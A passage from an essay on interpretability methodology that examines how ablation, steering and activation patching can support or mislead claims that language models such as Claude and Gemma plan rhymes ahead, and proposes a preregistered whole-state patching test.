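The third step is predicting what the intervention will do. Features for both "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, so anyone who trusted the graph could have guessed that suppressing "rabbit" would lead to "habit". The graph also implied that suppressing the rhyme feature would lead to an ending that did not rhyme, but nothing in the published account of the graph pointed to "jaguar" in particular. Lindsey and colleagues describe the interventions as tests of a hypothesis, and the results agreed with it. They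 do not report having recorded the expected words, effect sizes or success rate in advance.

Recording predictions before each experiment would have made the test stricter. The researchers could have drawn 100 new couplets at random and, for each one, written down the planned word, its likely replacement and the position where an intervention should work. They could also have marked the poems in which they found no plan. The share of correct predictions would then have measured how well they understood Claude's rhyming, including the cases where their method found nothing.

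### How much is a surprise worth?

The surprising result in the Claude study is somewhat less open to the bias that can enter when people group features by hand. The researchers expected improvisation, so they might have been inclined to see one path for rhyme and another for meaning. The "rabbit" features they found at the line break contradicted that hypothesis, so bias towards it can't explain them.

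But this protection lasted only until the team saw the first graph. By the time the researchers traced the word "like" and found the same features, they already suspected planning, so their expectations favoured the conclusion they eventually published.

Surprise can also make selection worse, because surprising cases are more attractive to study and publish. Anthropic's published cases already came from the minority of prompts on which its method worked well. Suppose, to take invented numbers, that a flawed method produces a striking but false pattern on 5% of prompts. A team that chooses one prompt in advance and predicts the pattern will succeed by accident 5% of the time. A team that tries 40 prompts and then picks the most striking case will have at least one false pattern to choose from with probability

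1 − 0.95<sup>40</sup> ≈ 0.87.

Interventions reduce this risk considerably. If each false pattern had a 5% chance of also passing an independent test, the chance of at least one false pattern passing across the 40 prompts would be 1 − 0.9975<sup>40</sup>, or about 10%. The interventions that led to "habit" and "green" provided this kind of support for the rhyme result.

Selection therefore casts little doubt on whether Claude planned the "rabbit" couplet, but much more on whether the couplet is typical. Someone who had read only the published example would probably have overestimated how often the team found planned rhymes in Claude and how many other models use the line break.

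## What can an intervention prove about a plan?

An intervention can prove that changing certain activations changes what a network does. To conclude that the network was planning, researchers also need evidence that those activations represent a later output and that the network uses them in the same way when nobody interferes.

Ablation tests whether the network needs a representation, steering tests whether a representation is enough to change behaviour, and patching tests whether the model uses the information at one position. Ablation showed that Claude needed the "rabbit" features for its original ending, but those features might have supplied only the subject of the line. Claude might never form a plan like the "green" one injected by steering unaided. Patching has the advantage of using activations from a real run, but copying a position's whole state (all its activations at one layer)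 also copies the subject, the tone and everything else stored there.

### Disturbing the network

A network learns to process the activations that its training inputs produce. If an intervention pushes activations outside that range, the result may be a poor guide to how the network normally works.

In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) found an example in the language model GPT-2 Small, which had to complete sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to". The researchers patched one direction in an MLP layer that seemed to encode which name came first. After the patch, the layer's contribution differed strongly between the two name orders, in the opposite way from normal. The patch had produced activations that the layer would not ordinarily have.

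Several controls help to separate a specific effect from a general disturbance:

- adding a random direction of the same length, to check that the chosen direction matters;
- making the same change at other positions and in other layers, to check that the location matters;
- keeping the change within the range that the activations reach in ordinary runs;
- copying activations from an unrelated prompt, to check that the copied information matters.

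Ma and Rui used the last of these when they patched the cue word at the end of the first line. They replaced its activations with zeros, or with activations from a sentence about the weather. These replacements rarely, if ever, produced the other prompt's rhyme. The intended patch produced it in up to 96% of samples from Gemma-3-27B and 90% from Qwen3-32B, although these peaks come from a single pair of prompts.

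### Opening a path that is normally closed

Even a patch of ordinary size can make a network use a path that it does not normally use. Makelov and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny network that receives a number *x*, computes three hidden values and outputs

*y* = 0 · *h*<sub>1</sub> + 2 · *h*<sub>2</sub> + 1 · *h*<sub>3</sub>.

The hidden values are (*x*, 0, *x*), so the output is always *x*. The first value varies with the input but can't affect the output. The second could affect the output but is always zero, and the third passes *x* to the output.

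Suppose the network receives 1, so its hidden values are (1, 0, 1). We patch in values from a run on 5, where they are (5, 0, 5), but only along the direction that changes *h*<sub>1</sub> and *h*<sub>2</sub> equally. The difference between the runs is (4, 0, 4), and its component along this direction is (2, 2, 0). The patched values are therefore (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 · 2 + 1 = 5. The network behaves as if it had received 5, but the change reached the output through *h*<sub>2</sub>, which the network never uses.

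The direction in GPT-2 seemed to work similarly. Makelov and colleagues found it with distributed alignment search, which trains a direction so that patching along it changes the output as desired. Patching this direction reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 46.7%, whereas copying the layer's entire activations slightly increased the preference. When they removed the part of the direction that could not affect the layer's output, patching the rest reduced the preference by only 13.5%. They call such results an interpretability illusion because the patch can create a variable that the model was not using.

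Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who developed distributed alignment search, reject this label in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that these effects are facts about how networks represent information, and that the test for an illusion would also classify *h*<sub>3</sub> as one, even though it carries the signal in the tiny network. In their calculation, removing the part of the *h*<sub>3</sub> direction that can't affect the output lowers the patched result from 5 to 1.8.

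However, this calculation shortens the remaining direction. If we restore its full length, the patch produces 5 again. It also produces 5 for the misleading direction, because in a network with one output the same direction remains in both cases. The tiny network therefore shows how the problem can arise, but this test can't detect the problem in that network.

The reply's criticism of the experiments is more convincing. The direction in GPT-2 changed the predicted name in only 4.2% of cases, which Wu and colleagues interpret as a failure to find any relevant structure. Makelov and colleagues had argued that a large shift in preference still matters, because several such components could together change the answer. In another experiment, Makelov and colleagues trained a direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues recommend training on many examples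 and testing on different ones, which shows whether a direction works beyond the cases used to find it. A whole-state patch is still needed to test whether the network itself produces an effect at that location.

### Choosing whatever gives the largest effect

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, examined why a trained direction often changes a model's output more than the whole state that contains it. They split a state into a direction and everything perpendicular to it, and proved that the effects of patching the two parts approximately add up:

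effect of whole state ≈ effect of direction + effect of the rest.

If the whole state raises the score of an answer by 3 points and one direction raises it by 9, the rest of the state must lower it by about 6. Training that rewards a larger effect tends to select such a direction and leave out the part that lowers the score.

For example, when the small model Qwen2.5-0.5B processed film reviews, a direction trained in this way moved its answer three times as far as the whole state did. Tanyel and Ayvaz then trained directions to match the whole state's effect instead. This removed most of the excess in tests at a point just before the output of fourteen models, so the excess came mainly from the training objective.

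Patching along trained directions also changed the output when applied at places where patching the whole state had no detectable effect, largely by changing where the model attended. This matters for claims about where a model stores a plan. Limiting the size of the patches to the natural difference between the two runs would not have prevented these effects, because no patch exceeded it.

Most planning studies get their directions from probes or averages, which don't select for a large effect. But researchers still select for one when they try many strengths and layers and report the most successful combination. Tanyel and Ayvaz did not test steering strengths, so we can't use their results to estimate how much this tuning has inflated the evidence for planning. Researchers can limit the problem by choosing the strength and layer on one set of inputs, then measuring the effect on another.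 They can also report the effect of a whole-state patch at the same position.

### When other parts compensate

Conversely, ablation can make an important component look unimportant. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a 7-billion-parameter language model as it completed factual statements, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played. They replaced one attention layer's output with its output on other prompts and measured how much every later layer then contributed to the answer.

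In their examples, a later attention layer partly compensated for the ablated one. When the researchers ablated layer 18, for instance, layer 20 contributed more than usual. Some late MLP layers, which normally lower the score of the leading answer, also lowered it less. For layers in the middle of the network, these two effects together restored about 70% of the lost score, so removing a layer that had contributed 2 points to the answer's score would reduce the final score by only about 0.6.

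A planned rhyme might survive an ablation for the same reason. In a related case, Gemma3 27B can find its rhyme from either the cue word or the line break. Researchers can check for compensation by measuring whether other parts contribute more after an ablation, and by ablating suspected backups together. McGrath and colleagues studied whole layers and left open whether individual features also compensate for one another.

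### Controls in the planning studies

The planning studies used different controls, and each leaves at least one useful comparison to be made.

| Study | Control used | Control still needed |
|---|---|---|
| Bush and colleagues | random directions of similar length, in every layer | activations copied from a run in which a wall blocks the short route |
| Taufeeque and colleagues | removing the contents of other channels | the same tests on a second trained network |
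| Jenner and colleagues | other squares, and attention heads for other chess pieces | inserting a different future move to redirect play |
| Cruz | patching squares from both of two possible lines | a measure in which one move's loss is not automatically another's gain |
| Lindsey and colleagues | the same injection at every token, for one couplet | random features in the 25 poems, with strengths reported |
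| Maar and colleagues | test lines separate from those used to compute the steering vectors | comparable steering strengths across models |
| Ma and Rui | zeros and an unrelated sentence at the cue word, random attention heads at the line break | many more than five pairs of prompts |
| Hanna and Ameisen | random features, when testing "a" and "an" | a whole-state patch, when testing rhymes |
| Nainani and colleagues | excluding nonsensical output | checking that the new words lead to a particular target |
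| Jacopin | injection at every token, then a whole-state patch at the line break | the same whole-state patch in larger models |

### A strong test of rhyme planning

Gemma-3-27B is a good model for a stronger test. Researchers can change its rhyme by patching its activations at the line break, but they don't know whether the model stores a chosen word there or only the sound that the next line has to match. The test would check whether the model has chosen the second line's last word by the line break and writes the line to reach that word.

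The researchers would first collect pairs of first lines that end in the same word and have similar subjects, but that the model usually completes with different rhymes. For example, the model might follow "The sailors pulled the ropes in tight" with a line ending in "night", and "The sailors lashed the lamp down tight" with one ending in "light". Because both first lines end in "tight", looking up the sound alone would not explain why the model switches rhymes.

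Researchers would use some pairs to choose the layer, then fix the layer, the scoring rule and the result that would count as failure. They would also record the expected last word for each of 100 new pairs and report how many first lines they discarded because the model had no usual ending for them.

For each new pair, the researchers would copy the whole state at the line break from the "lamp" prompt into the "ropes" prompt, so there would be no intervention strength to tune. But the copied state also contains information about a lamp, which could lead to "light" even if the model had not planned that word. They would therefore also copy the state from a prompt that has the same "lamp" sentence but asks for prose. That state should contain the information about the lamp but no planned rhyme.

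| State copied into the "ropes" prompt | If the model stores a chosen word | If only the subject matters |
|---|---|---|
| "lamp" line from a poem | more endings in "light" | more endings in "light" |
| "lamp" line from prose | little change | more endings in "light" |
| another line that leads to "night" | little change | little change |

The prose comparison is useful only if the patched poems still rhyme, since the copied state might also make the model stop writing verse. To test whether location matters, the researchers would repeat the first patch at the comma before the line break. Ma and Rui found that patching the comma hardly ever changed the rhyme in this model.

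The researchers would next test whether the patch also affected the words before the last one. They would remove the last word from the original and patched lines, then let the model complete both without a patch. If the patched model had been writing towards "light", the model should complete the patched lines with "light" more often than it does the original lines or those written with the prose state.

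To test whether the model relies on its stored word, researchers would replace the state at the line break with the average over many other first lines that end in "tight". This should preserve the sound but remove most information about any particular word. The model should then write "night" less often but still rhyme. If nothing changes, the researchers should make the same replacement at "tight" too, in case that position holds a second copy.

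Each pair should count once, because repeated samples from the same pair are not independent. If the patch works in 30 of 100 pairs, the 95% margin of error is about nine percentage points. The researchers could decide beforehand that the poem state must produce the expected word in at least 20 more pairs than the prose state.

A clearly smaller difference would refute the claim that the model stores a usable choice of word at the line break. If the last word changed but the earlier words did not lead up to it, the model would have planned forward but not backward. Testing whether the model had chosen a word anywhere in the first line would require copying the states at every position where the two first lines differ, which would amount to replacing the prompt. The test can therefore refute a claim about a particular planning site much more easily than the claim that the model plans at all.
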